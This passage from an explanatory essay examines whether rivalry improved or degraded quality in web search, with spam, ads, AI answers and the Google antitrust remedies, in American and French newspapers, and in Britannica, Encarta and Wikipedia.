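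The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were richer and better educated than American adults in general. The researchers also had ties to both Microsoft and Google. Microsoft supplied data, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### Spam from outside

Many people who complained about Google in the early 2020s blamed search spam, meaning pages made to rank highly rather than to help readers. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested the complaint on product reviews. They wrote 7,392 queries like "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on without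 identifying the user.

Review sites often earn money from affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. About 2 percent of pages in a large sample of the web had such links, but 29 percent of Google's results, 42 percent of Bing's and 41 percent of DuckDuckGo's did. The figure was 18 percent for a simple research engine that ranked pages by their words alone. On average, higher-ranked pages in the commercial engines' results had more affiliate links and more repetitive text than lower-ranked ones. The researchers also examined the websites that appeared most often in each engine's results, and classed 9 percent of Google's as outright spam, compared with 23 percent of Bing's and 31 percent of DuckDuckGo's.

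Google made eleven major changes to its ranking system during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results within two weeks of an update, and then pages with many affiliate links gradually recovered. Bing cut the number of links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023, though Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether this was a deliberate crackdown. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. But the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all three engines, which the researchers took as a sign that the writing was getting worse. They saw the year as a constant struggle between engines and spammers in which neither side gained a lasting advantage.

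This evidence points more to an attack from outside than to greed by the engines' owners, since spammers wrote the pages and got them past all three engines. Google had the least spam, although it should have had the most if dominance made an owner careless. But DuckDuckGo gets its web results from Microsoft, so the comparison is between only two systems, and Google may have filtered better because it had more money and data. Greed could still have played some part. A company that loses less than 1 percent of its revenue when results get noticeably worse has little financial reason to fight spam harder. Google also sells the ads on many other websites, so it can earn money from pages that it ought to filter out.

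The study also provides little evidence about search in general. Sellers have more reason to target a search for "best headphones" than one for a train timetable or the symptoms of measles. The measurements began after the complaints had started, so they cannot show whether Google was better in 2015. They ended in 2023, and AI has since made spam much cheaper to write.

### Are more ads worse for searchers?

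People who think search has declined often point to a search engine's ad load, which is easy to count. Google has changed its ad load in both directions. In 2016 it removed the ads to the right of its desktop results and raised the limit on ads above them from three to four. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Google's Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, explains why the company had halved its ad load on mobile search.

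Google studied what people learn from the ads they see. For a time, it showed two randomly chosen groups different ads, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. People who had seen irrelevant ads, or had clicked through to poor websites, became less likely to click on ads at all, and people who had seen good ads became more likely to. Showing fewer and better ads could therefore leave Google's long-run revenue unchanged, or even raise it.

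This kind of discipline does not require a rival, because a monopolist also loses money when its users stop looking at its ads. But the discipline only protects users from ads they learn to ignore, and it gives Google no reason to lower the prices advertisers pay. The three researchers worked for Google, though the company did act on their findings.

*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2024), by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang, analyzes an experiment in which a search engine made its ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. People who saw the more prominent ads used the engine more, and the difference lasted after the experiment ended. It was larger among people who had previously used the engine to get to a competitor. More prominent ads also sent more visitors to newer websites, which suggests that people may like ads because they can show shops or services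 that the ordinary results do not yet include.

At the levels this engine tested, more search ads increased use, contrary to the simple model of advertising, in which each ad drives some users away. A rival's arrival might therefore give an engine no reason to cut its ads, and the number of ads would be a poor measure of decline. The experiment compared only two levels of advertising, so it cannot show what happens when ads fill the whole screen. Use is also an imperfect sign of benefit, because someone who mistakes an ad for an independent recommendation may still be satisfied. That is why the FTC cared about labels.

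### Engines that charge their users

Neeva, a search engine that opened to the public in 2021, charged a subscription and so had no advertisers to please. Its co-founder Sridhar Ramaswamy had run Google's advertising business. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and its founders said that getting people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine at all. At the trial, Ramaswamy testified that defaults were "enormously powerful" despite "pious prose" about competition being a click away. Mehta found that Neeva failed largely because it could not attract and keep enough users. No mobile device offered it as an alternative default, and it had to rely on people downloading its app.

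Kagi, another search engine without ads, opened to the public in 2022 and had about 50,000 paying members by mid-2025. Members can block websites or raise their favourites in the rankings. Kagi draws partly on other companies' indexes, so it has not had to pay for a complete copy of the web. Its survival suggests that a small search engine can do without advertising if enough people care about search to pay for it. This does not show that subscriptions could support search for everyone, and people who pay for a search engine are probably better than most at judging one.

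The contrast is consistent with the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which people had to use an unfamiliar engine before they could value it. Neither company's record is much evidence about whether Google's quality fell, but Neeva's failure shows why even a better engine might not put pressure on Google.

### Answers from AI

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave Google the kind of rival that search had lacked. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, built the technology into Bing a few months later. Mehta otherwise rejected the claim that Google innovated only under pressure, but he considered the launch of its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, a clear example of Google responding to competition.

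Google's response was fast and careless. In February 2023 a promotional demonstration of Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews, summaries above the ordinary search results, for all its American users. One of them suggested putting glue on pizza. Google made more than a dozen changes within weeks, including limits on the use of jokes and forum posts as sources. Users could easily see that the glue advice was wrong, which gave Google a strong reason to fix it quickly, but they might not notice a wrong dose of medicine. The race-to-the-bottom argument predicts this kind of haste, but these are isolated errors, and ordinary web pages also contain mistakes.

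AI answers soon became common. *Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on Links When an AI Summary Appears in the Results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent of visits without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of the visits that had one. By July 2025 Google reported two billion monthly users of AI Overviews worldwide. It has also added AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a conversation, so the share of searches with an AI answer is probably higher today.

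Fewer clicks could mean that people got their answers faster, an improvement they would notice. The questions that trigger summaries also differ from other questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference in clicks. But websites lose the visits that pay for their work, and people who don't open a summary's sources can't tell whether it is accurate. Spammers also have a new target in the summaries, which they try to influence through what marketers call generative engine optimization.

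### The remedies and the appeals

Mehta designed the remedies against Google partly to keep its dominance in search from carrying over into AI, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment on December 5, 2025. The remedies therefore cover AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, and they let companies such as OpenAI claim the same help as Microsoft or DuckDuckGo.

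Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change defaults every year and to set different ones for different uses, such as private browsing. It must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its index, share some data on how people search, and supply them with search results and text ads for five years. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that so that the competitor has to build its own engine. Mehta rejected a forced sale of Google's Chrome browser, compulsory choice screens, and a complete ban on payments for defaults.

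The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that these measures will change much. Using Bing's records, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent and would barely change market shares. They call this part of their work speculative. At the trial, Google's expert Edward Fox had attributed only 2.9 percent of the quality gap between Google and Bing to the amount of user data. Mehta gave that estimate little weight. He reasoned that if Google could do as well with so much less data, it would have pursued the finding outside the courtroom. Another expert pointed out that Google had used its data to invent its ranking methods over 20 years, and that no such experiment could reproduce this.

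Allcott and colleagues also support Mehta's doubts about choice screens. They estimate that showing one when Chrome is installed would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points but leave each user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. They found more promise in a remedy no court has ordered, which would make Bing the first default and show a choice screen after people have had time to try it. In their model, this would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

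Both sides have appealed. Google gave notice in January 2026 and, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported, asked to put the ruling on hold during the appeal. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's argument that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the engine that gave their users the best experience. The US Department of Justice wants the appeals court to reconsider the ban on payments but has dropped its demand for a sale of Chrome. It argues that Mehta rejected the ban because of possible harm to companies such as Apple, without first deciding whether competition could recover while the payments continue. Mehta said he might return to the question if competition does not recover.

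The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by October 21, 2026. The two sides jointly asked for one as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before the trial court about what the remedies require. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the government of demanding more than Mehta ordered.

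## Did rivalry make newspapers better or worse?

Newspapers have a longer and more varied history of rivalry than search engines. In 1900 most large American cities had at least three competing dailies, while many places today have one paper or none. Researchers have measured party bias, newsroom size and political coverage at various points in between, but never all three for the same papers over the same years.

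### How party papers became independent

Early American newspapers often worked for a political party. As secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson used State Department money to pay the editor of a paper that supported him, and parties later rewarded loyal editors with printing contracts and jobs such as postmaster. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) uses newspaper directories to trace how this changed in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11 percent of the dailies called themselves independent. By 1920, 62 percent did, or 40 percent excluding those that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

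A newspaper could change its label without changing what it printed, so the three economists also looked at language. In scanned newspapers, mostly from small towns, "slander" appeared about once for every twelve mentions of the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, and once for every thirty in the 1920s. "Honest", which papers used to defend their own side's politicians, became about half as common. Books also became less emotional, but about fifty years earlier, so newspapers were not just following a change in how everyone wrote.

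They then compared how 17 papers covered each of two scandals fifty years apart. In September 1872 the New York Sun published a letter suggesting that a congressman had handed out shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, to leading politicians, nearly all of them Republicans. Eight of the 17 papers supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant. Four of those did not report the letter that month, though they alluded to it, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Pro-Grant papers used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times on average in the first two paragraphs of an article, while papers that opposed Grant did so 0.3 times.

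The second scandal, Teapot Dome, began in April 1922 with the news that the government had leased a naval oil reserve in Wyoming to a private company. By then hardly any paper's news reports accused people of lying or used "we". But three of the eight Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others reported only one of the eight main facts. Party papers had become more polite but not much more forthcoming. The bigger change was that most city readers could now buy an independent paper that carried the story.

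Gentzkow and colleagues explain the rise of independent newspapers as a trade-off between the profit from printing a story and the gain from suppressing it. A story that attracts extra readers earns the newspaper the advertising revenue they bring in, minus the cost of supplying their copies. The owner suppresses the story only if a politician's money, or the owner's own loyalties, are worth more than that profit. If 2,000 extra readers bring in a cent each after costs, a politician can keep the story out for anything over $20. If 20,000 do, it takes more than $200. Growing cities increase the profit by adding readers, and cheaper paper increases it by lowering the cost of each copy.

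A rival can raise C too. In a town with one paper, most people buy it whatever it leaves out, but in a town with two, the one that prints a story takes readers from the one that doesn't. Competition also makes bribery more expensive, according to a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. A politician has to pay every paper to suppress a story, and each can ask for as much as a monopolist would, because if it published while the others kept quiet, it would have the story to itself.

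These changes happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910, and daily circulation in the large cities rose from 1.4 million in 1870 to 20.5 million in 1920. Independent papers gained most where the population grew fastest, and Gentzkow and colleagues calculate that population growth could explain about a third of the independents' gain in circulation.

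The number of rivals fits the timing of the spread of independence less well. The share of these cities with at least three dailies rose from 31 percent in 1870 to 65 percent in 1890, then slipped to 55 percent by 1920. The cities lost a net 46 papers in the 1910s, yet that was one of the two decades when independence spread fastest. Most of the decade's new independents were party papers that had dropped or loosened their affiliation, perhaps because a paper with fewer rivals could hope to sell to both parties' supporters.

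Looking at advertising on its own, Petrova (2011) found in *Newspapers and Parties* that places with higher advertising revenues in the 1880s were more likely to have newspapers independent of political parties. Independent papers might have attracted more advertisers, so Petrova also used local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected what papers could charge for ads but presumably had little to do with party politics. The result held. An earlier version (Petrova 2009) also found that new papers were more likely to start out as independents where advertising rates were higher. Advertising, which drives the decline in Harris's account of social media, helped make newspapers independent of political parties.

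### The yellow press and the New York Times

Independence from parties did not make newspapers accurate. Joseph Pulitzer, who bought the New York World in 1883, built a huge readership with crime stories, illustrations and crusades against corruption. In 1895 William Randolph Hearst bought the rival Journal, sold it for a cent, half the price of the World, and hired away much of Pulitzer's Sunday staff. Pulitzer cut the World's price to a cent the next year. Critics called the style of both papers "yellow journalism", after a comic-strip character that appeared in each.

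The rivalry was most intense when the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 men. Within two days, before any investigation had reported, the Journal blamed an enemy on its front page and offered $50,000 for proof of who had done it. In 1976 a study led by the American admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's own ammunition.

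Competition seems to have made the two papers less accurate, and few readers in New York could check what they printed. But this evidence covers only two papers in one city, and both also exposed real wrongdoing. The historian W. Joseph Campbell has argued that, contrary to legend, the yellow press did not cause the war with Spain that followed. The World and the Journal also competed on price, which left each with less to spend per reader, so the effects of competing on sensation are hard to separate from the effects of competing on price.

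The New York Times recovered during this contest. When Adolph Ochs, a publisher from Tennessee, took it over in 1896, it sold about 9,000 copies a day and was losing money. Ochs kept out the comics and the most lurid stories, expanded the business news and adopted the slogan "All the News That's Fit to Print". In 1898 he cut the price from three cents to one, and within a year circulation rose from about 25,000 to about 75,000.

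Ochs sold reliable news at the same price as the yellow papers and relied on advertisers who wanted to reach respectable readers. That strategy needs a city with many such readers, and New York was the largest in the country. The Times is also famous because it survived, and a fair test would have to count the other sober papers of the period that did not.

### What does another newspaper add?

In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) studied how competing American newspapers affected one another. They used data from 1924, when hundreds of towns had more than one daily and radio was still new. They classified papers by the party they had ever declared for, because many that now called themselves independent had kept their old slant. This is also a reason to doubt that 62 percent of big-city dailies were really independent by 1920.

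Readers preferred papers that agreed with them. Where the Republican share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers sold 10 percent more relative to Democratic ones. That preference alone would have made every paper in a Republican town Republican. But for each Republican paper already in a town, a new paper was 15 percentage points less likely to affiliate with the Republicans.

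The researchers built a model from these patterns and simulated 1,910 towns that could have supported a daily. In the baseline, 143 towns had at least one paper from each side. Only 68 would have if every paper had chosen its side as though it had no rivals, and 62 if a single owner had controlled all the papers in each town. Competition therefore roughly doubled the number of towns where voters could read both sides, although only 3 percent of households did so. These results come from a model, but observed choices by readers and publishers determine most of its numbers.

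Competition for advertisers, by contrast, limited competition for readers. In a simulation where competing papers set their advertising rates together, they earned more per reader and cut subscription prices to attract more readers. The number of towns with several papers rose from 256 to 400, and the number with both parties' papers rose from 143 to 225. When papers set subscription prices together instead, those prices rose by more than a third and readers were worse off.

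Newspapers can offer a range of viewpoints without reporting well, since two partisan papers could each leave out whatever hurt their own side. Cagé (2017), in *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, came closer to measuring the effort behind the news. She compared French départements (roughly counties) where a new local daily opened with similar ones where none did, from 1944 to 2014.

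A new newspaper cut the circulation of existing ones by nearly 20 percent and their revenue by 38 to 43 percent. The existing newspapers then employed 19 to 35 percent fewer journalists. Some journalists had moved to the new newspaper, and the total number in the county did not rise. In the years for which Cagé could classify content, 2005 to 2012, an additional newspaper in the county was associated with a 9 to 13 percent fall in the share of hard news (public affairs rather than sport or entertainment). Turnout at mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional newspaper.

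The damage depended on how similar the readers were. Where they were most alike, existing papers lost half of their journalists. In counties with more varied populations, a new paper in recent decades had little impact, according to Cagé (2019), *Media competition, information provision and political participation*. Cagé explains why in a 2014 draft. A newsroom costs the same whether its work reaches 10,000 readers or 100,000. If all readers will pay about the same for quality, a newcomer takes half of them, and each paper has half as much money to spend on reporting. If some readers will pay much more than others, one paper can offer higher quality than the old monopolist did and the other lower quality, and people who had never bought a paper may start to.

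Publishers do not choose where to open papers at random, but Cagé checked that circulation, revenue and staff had followed similar paths in both groups of counties before the newcomers arrived. A bigger uncertainty is what the number of journalists measures. Two reporters at the same council meeting duplicate each other's work but may catch each other's mistakes, and Cagé did not measure accuracy. Cagé's draft also cites a study by Francesco Drago and colleagues, who found that new local papers in Italian towns raised both readership and turnout. Cagé suggests this may be because Italian readers were more varied.

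Berry and Waldfogel (2010), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, compared American cities of different sizes and found that larger ones had better newspapers, but not many more of them. In their earlier draft (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002), which covered 283 metropolitan areas, a city with 10 percent more people had about 10 percent more restaurants but only about 5 percent more dailies, most of them suburban. Its largest newsroom had between 5 and 6 percent more staff. Newspapers in bigger cities also won more Pulitzer Prizes, the main American awards for journalism, per member of staff.

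Fixed costs again explain this. A restaurant that serves better food pays more for every meal, so cheap places can undercut it, but a newspaper that hires another good reporter pays the same salary however many copies it sells. The largest paper can therefore offer more journalism at about the same price, and smaller papers struggle to match it. Among the 25 largest cities, only New York had three major metropolitan dailies, and the leading paper in each city had around half of the circulation or more. The best journalism was often in places with few direct rivals, because those places had the most readers to share its cost.

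The findings from 1924, France and modern American cities are compatible because the researchers measured different qualities in markets of different sizes. Suppose a town can pay for 50 journalists. If a second paper appeals to the same readers as the first, the town may end up with two newsrooms of 25 that cover the same meetings, as in Cagé's study. If half the town is Republican and half Democratic, the two papers may take opposite sides, as they did in 1924. Readers gain a second viewpoint, but each newsroom is still smaller than a single paper's would be. If the town grows to four times its size, it can support two newsrooms of 100, each larger than the original monopolist's.

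Between 1870 and 1920, the total circulation of American newspapers grew much faster than the number of papers. But in the French counties, a new paper hardly enlarged the readership, so it took most of its income from existing papers. Rivalry was therefore more likely to help when the market was growing or when readers wanted different things.

### When the advertising left

Advertising had paid for much of this journalism. In 2000 American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from circulation. About 40 percent of the advertising revenue came from classified ads, the short notices for jobs, flats and second-hand cars. Craigslist, a website that publishes most such notices for free, opened in San Francisco in 1995 and spread across the country, reaching 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008.

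Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's gradual spread to separate its effect from the internet's other effects on newspapers. They compared more than 1,500 papers before and after the site arrived in their county. Craigslist publishes no news and did not try to maximize profit. After the researchers allowed for population and internet quality, the timing of its arrival was unrelated to the existing condition of local newspapers.

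Papers in the counties Craigslist entered cut about 6 percent of their jobs. The cut was 14 percent at papers that had employed a manager for classified ads, and so presumably depended on them more. The number of papers and the number of pages did not change significantly. But editors who covered politics lost their jobs more often than those who covered sport or entertainment. Mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30 percent, while mentions of national party leaders did not fall.

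People who were interested in news then stopped reading their local paper, and Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that they replaced it with online news, radio or television. Turnout in national elections did not change. But voters became less likely to split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates gained support, perhaps because people knew less about the individuals on the ballot.

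Craigslist took the papers' advertisers without offering readers another source of news, so better reporting would not have won the money back. Neither popular account of platform decline describes this kind of competitor. Because Craigslist lowered the value of each extra reader, papers had less reason to pay for stories that attract readers, as in the trade-off from the party-press era. It also made a good reputation less valuable, as in the fact-checking example.

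France had an earlier version of the same shock when television began to carry advertising in the late 1960s. National newspapers depended on advertising that could move to television, while local papers were less exposed. Angelucci and Cagé (2019), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, compared the two groups from 1960 to 1974. The national papers published less content that needed a lot of journalism and lowered their subscription prices. According to a Columbia Business School summary, their advertising revenue fell 24 percent relative to local papers, and their number of journalists fell 21 percent. Other versions of the study give smaller figures.

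Readers could see immediately that their paper was cheaper, but they could not tell which stories had gone unreported. However, the political turbulence in France during these years may have affected national and local papers differently, independently of television.

As newspapers' advertising income shrank, investment funds bought many of them. The economists Michael Ewens, Arpit Gupta and Sabrina Howell studied American local papers bought by private-equity funds, which try to raise a company's profits and usually sell it within a few years. After the buyouts, the papers employed fewer reporters and editors. They published less local news and more national news, which is cheaper because a chain can print the same article in all its papers. Turnout in local elections fell. But the papers also gained digital readers and were less likely to close.

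Cutting a local paper to increase the owner's profit resembles the last stage of Doctorow's sequence. The funds faced little competition in print, since most American towns by then had only one daily, but strong competition for advertising online. Some of the papers might otherwise have closed, which could have been worse for readers.

### What readers click on

News sites that depend on online advertising compete for clicks, and they can measure within hours which headlines get the most. In a 2023 paper, Claire Robertson, Nicolas Pröllochs and colleagues analyzed headline tests run by Upworthy, an American website known for uplifting stories with enticing headlines. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and kept the one that drew the most clicks. The data cover about 105,000 versions of stories, with 5.7 million clicks.

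Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, for example from 1,000 clicks to about 1,023. Positive words lowered it. The effect is small for a single story, but an editor who follows every test will gradually publish gloomier headlines, even without meaning to alarm people. Headlines with sad words also did better, but those with fearful words did worse, so the result doesn't show that frightening headlines generally win.

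The experiment shows what visitors to one site clicked on, and a negative headline can be accurate. It also doesn't directly measure the effect of rivalry, because a site with no competitors would earn more from extra clicks too. A paper whose readers already subscribe depends less on each click, though it still wants them to open the stories they have paid for.

### Who still pays for reporting

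The New York Times began charging regular online readers in 2011. By late 2025 it had more than 12 million subscribers, and its newsroom is much larger than in 2011. It has grown partly because subscribers also get games, recipes and product reviews, so people who come for the crossword help pay for foreign reporting. Newspapers once used classified ads and sports results in much the same way. But newsroom size measures effort rather than accuracy, and few other papers can follow the same strategy. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, only 18 percent of people across 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the past year.

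Subscribers can also punish a loss of independence, if they notice it. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, stopped the Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing a candidate for president. NPR reported that more than 250,000 people cancelled their digital subscriptions within days. In February 2026 the Post laid off about a third of its staff. The paper was already losing money before the cancellations, so they were not the only cause. Still, the case shows that a rich owner does not guarantee a newsroom's budget or its freedom.

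The Guardian, a British newspaper, belongs to a trust that the Scott family, then its owners, set up in 1936 to protect its independence. The trust has an endowment of about £1.3 billion and no shareholders who expect dividends. The paper has kept its website largely free to read and collected more than £100 million from online readers in the year to March 2025, much of it in voluntary contributions. The endowment gives it financial room to resist a race to the bottom, but it still faces pressure on costs because it has often spent more than it earned.

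Public funding also frees an organization from advertisers, but exposes it to politicians. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, gets most of its income from a household licence fee (£180 a year from April 2026), and the government sets the level. In 2009 James Curran and colleagues compared what people in Denmark, Finland, Britain and the United States knew about the news. Americans, whose television is mostly commercial, knew least about international affairs, and the gap between more and less educated people was widest in the United States. The countries also differ in schooling and much else, so public broadcasting may explain only part of this.

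Secure funding does not prevent errors either. In November 2025 the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned over a documentary that had joined two separate parts of a speech by Donald Trump, making him appear to call directly for violence. The programme had aired a year earlier, but the error became a scandal only after the Daily Telegraph, which often criticizes the BBC, published a leaked internal memo. Rivals can improve accuracy by exposing one another's mistakes, even when they do not compete for the same money.

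American public broadcasters lost much of their federal funding in 2025. In July Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already promised to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed most of its budget on to about 1,500 local radio and television stations. The corporation's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Large stations in rich cities can ask their audiences for more money, but small rural stations relied on the grants for a much larger share of their income.

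Many of those stations serve areas that have already lost their newspapers. *The State of Local News* (2025), a report by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, found that the United States has lost almost 40 percent of its local newspapers since 2005, including more than 130 in the previous year. It found 213 counties with no local news source and another 1,524 with only one, which leaves about 50 million Americans with little or no access to local news.

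The counties without a local news source are mostly rural, and their residents are poorer, older and less educated than the average American. More than 300 local news start-ups opened in the five years before the report, but most are in metropolitan areas, where subscribers and donors are easier to find. Losing a paper also costs people who never read it. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that after a local newspaper closed, the interest rate that local governments paid on long-term borrowing rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, which they attribute to weaker scrutiny of public spending. Taxpayers pay the extra interest and are unlikely to connect it with the closure.

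## Did encyclopedias keep their quality, and why?

Newspapers cut their reporting when their advertising income fell. Encyclopedia publishers lost income even faster in the 1990s, but their readers fared much better. Cheap rivals ruined Encyclopædia Britannica's business without making its articles noticeably less reliable, and Wikipedia, which most people now use instead, has no advertisers or paid writers.

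### Britannica and Encarta

For most of the twentieth century, Britannica sold its volumes door to door. In the early 1990s a 32-volume set cost $1,600, according to NYU Stern's *Britannica and Encarta* (2002). Microsoft tried to license Britannica's text for a CD-ROM encyclopedia, then World Book's. Neither agreed, so it turned to Funk & Wagnalls, a cheap set sold mostly in supermarkets, according to Information Today. Encarta appeared in 1993. The Rumpus' *The Story of Encarta* (2009) says Microsoft had once hoped to charge $1,000 or more, but competing discs cost $395 by then, and a price war brought Encarta down to $99. Microsoft also gave it away with many new computers. By 1996 Britannica's sales had fallen to about half their 1990 level, and its owners had to sell the company.

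In "The Reference Wars" (2017), the economist Shane Greenstein argues that a conflict between Britannica's print and digital businesses slowed the company down. He rejects the usual story that its managers failed to see digital publishing coming. The company had released a multimedia encyclopedia on CD-ROM under its Compton's brand in 1989, four years before Encarta, and put Britannica itself online in 1994. But its salespeople earned hundreds of dollars in commission on each printed set, and a cheap disc would have destroyed that income.

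Britannica, written by leading scholars, lost sales to Encarta, which added video clips to the text of a supermarket encyclopedia. Those lost sales are a poor measure of how much reliable information people lost, because Britannica's own market research had found that the typical owner opened the volumes less than once a year. The historian Yoni Appelbaum argues in *Wikipedia Didn't Kill Britannica. Windows Did*, a Wired article reposted on Little Green Footballs, that middle-class parents bought the set to give their children an edge, and that other technology then took over that role. Encarta also reached homes that would never have spent $1,600 on an encyclopedia, and Microsoft improved it by buying Collier's Encyclopedia and adding its text.

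Encarta's sales peaked in 2000, and Microsoft closed it in 2009. Britannica gave its articles away online for a while and then went back to charging for them. By the time it stopped printing in 2012, it had lost most of its audience, but its articles were still good. Fortune's *A bittersweet bye bye to Britannica* (2012) still described it as authoritative, but when a Britannica page appeared in search results, people opened it less than once in 200 searches.

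### How accurate is Wikipedia?

The internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales and the philosopher Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001 as an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. Its reputation was poor in 2005. For about four months that year, its biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

That December the science journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia with Britannica, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005). The journal sent 50 pairs of articles on scientific topics to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and got 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 123 errors in Britannica (2.9 per article) and 162 in Wikipedia (3.9 per article), according to *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers run. The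 reviewers counted four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

Encyclopædia Britannica's rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), objected that some of the texts came from the company's yearbook or student edition, that Nature had cut and spliced others, and that nobody had checked the reviewers' complaints. Nature (2006) refused to retract the article, arguing that because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each text came from, their mistakes should have affected both equally. This answers the complaint about unchecked reviews but not the one about splicing, since cutting a Britannica article could create omissions that the reviewers counted as errors. Even if the error counts are fair, they cover only science, where articles attract knowledgeable volunteers and there is usually a right answer.

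*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared 3,918 pairs of articles about American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica. It measured slant by counting phrases that members of one party in Congress use more than members of the other, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were further from neutral overall. The gap was smaller for Wikipedia articles that had been revised more often. It almost disappeared when measured per word, since Wikipedia's articles are longer and have more room for such phrases. A phrase count cannot show whether an article is accurate or which facts it leaves out.

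Nobody has repeated Nature's comparison on a large scale, but researchers have run narrower tests. In 2014 Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared Wikipedia's articles on 100 common drugs with pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7 percent of the drug information was accurate. But the articles included only 84 percent of what the textbooks covered, and a patient reading about a drug is unlikely to notice what is missing.

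Sina Semnani and colleagues at Stanford (2025) looked for errors in English Wikipedia without using an outside authority. They built an AI system that searches it for statements that contradict one another, and had people check the system's findings on a random sample. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the encyclopedia's facts conflict with another fact in it. At least one fact in each conflicting pair must be wrong, but the method misses any error that nothing else in the encyclopedia contradicts.

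### Money, records and sources

Wikipedia has kept this level of accuracy while growing to more than 66 million articles across all its languages by December 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, a charity that Wales set up in 2003, runs the website on roughly $200 million a year, mostly from donations. It sells no ads, so it gains little from keeping readers on a page or giving them lurid headlines. It still needs an audience, because it asks for donations on the site. Volunteers write the articles, so the encyclopedia does not lose its writers when donations fall.

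Wikipedia also keeps every version of every article and records who made each change. Anyone can restore an earlier version with a few clicks, so vandalism usually takes longer to write than to remove. Automated programs called bots do much of this work. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), bots made 2 to 4 percent of the edits on English Wikipedia in 2006 and about 16 percent by 2009.

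The citation rules deal with hidden quality more directly. Contributors may not publish their own research, and they must be able to attribute what they write to a reliable published source. Most readers never check a footnote, but the few who do can correct the article for everyone else. In the fact-checking example, a higher chance of discovery made accuracy worthwhile for a company. On Wikipedia it also makes accuracy easier to achieve, because whoever finds a mistake can fix it. The rules don't keep out every poor source, however. Volunteers keep a list of sources they have discussed repeatedly, and Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that about a fifth of the Wikipedia articles they examined cited at least one source that the list marks as generally unreliable.

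### The threat to leave

Wikipedia publishes its text under a free licence, which lets anyone copy and change it if they credit the source and release their version under the same terms. Dissatisfied contributors can therefore copy all the articles and run their own version of the project, called a fork. They lose only the readers and colleagues who stay behind.

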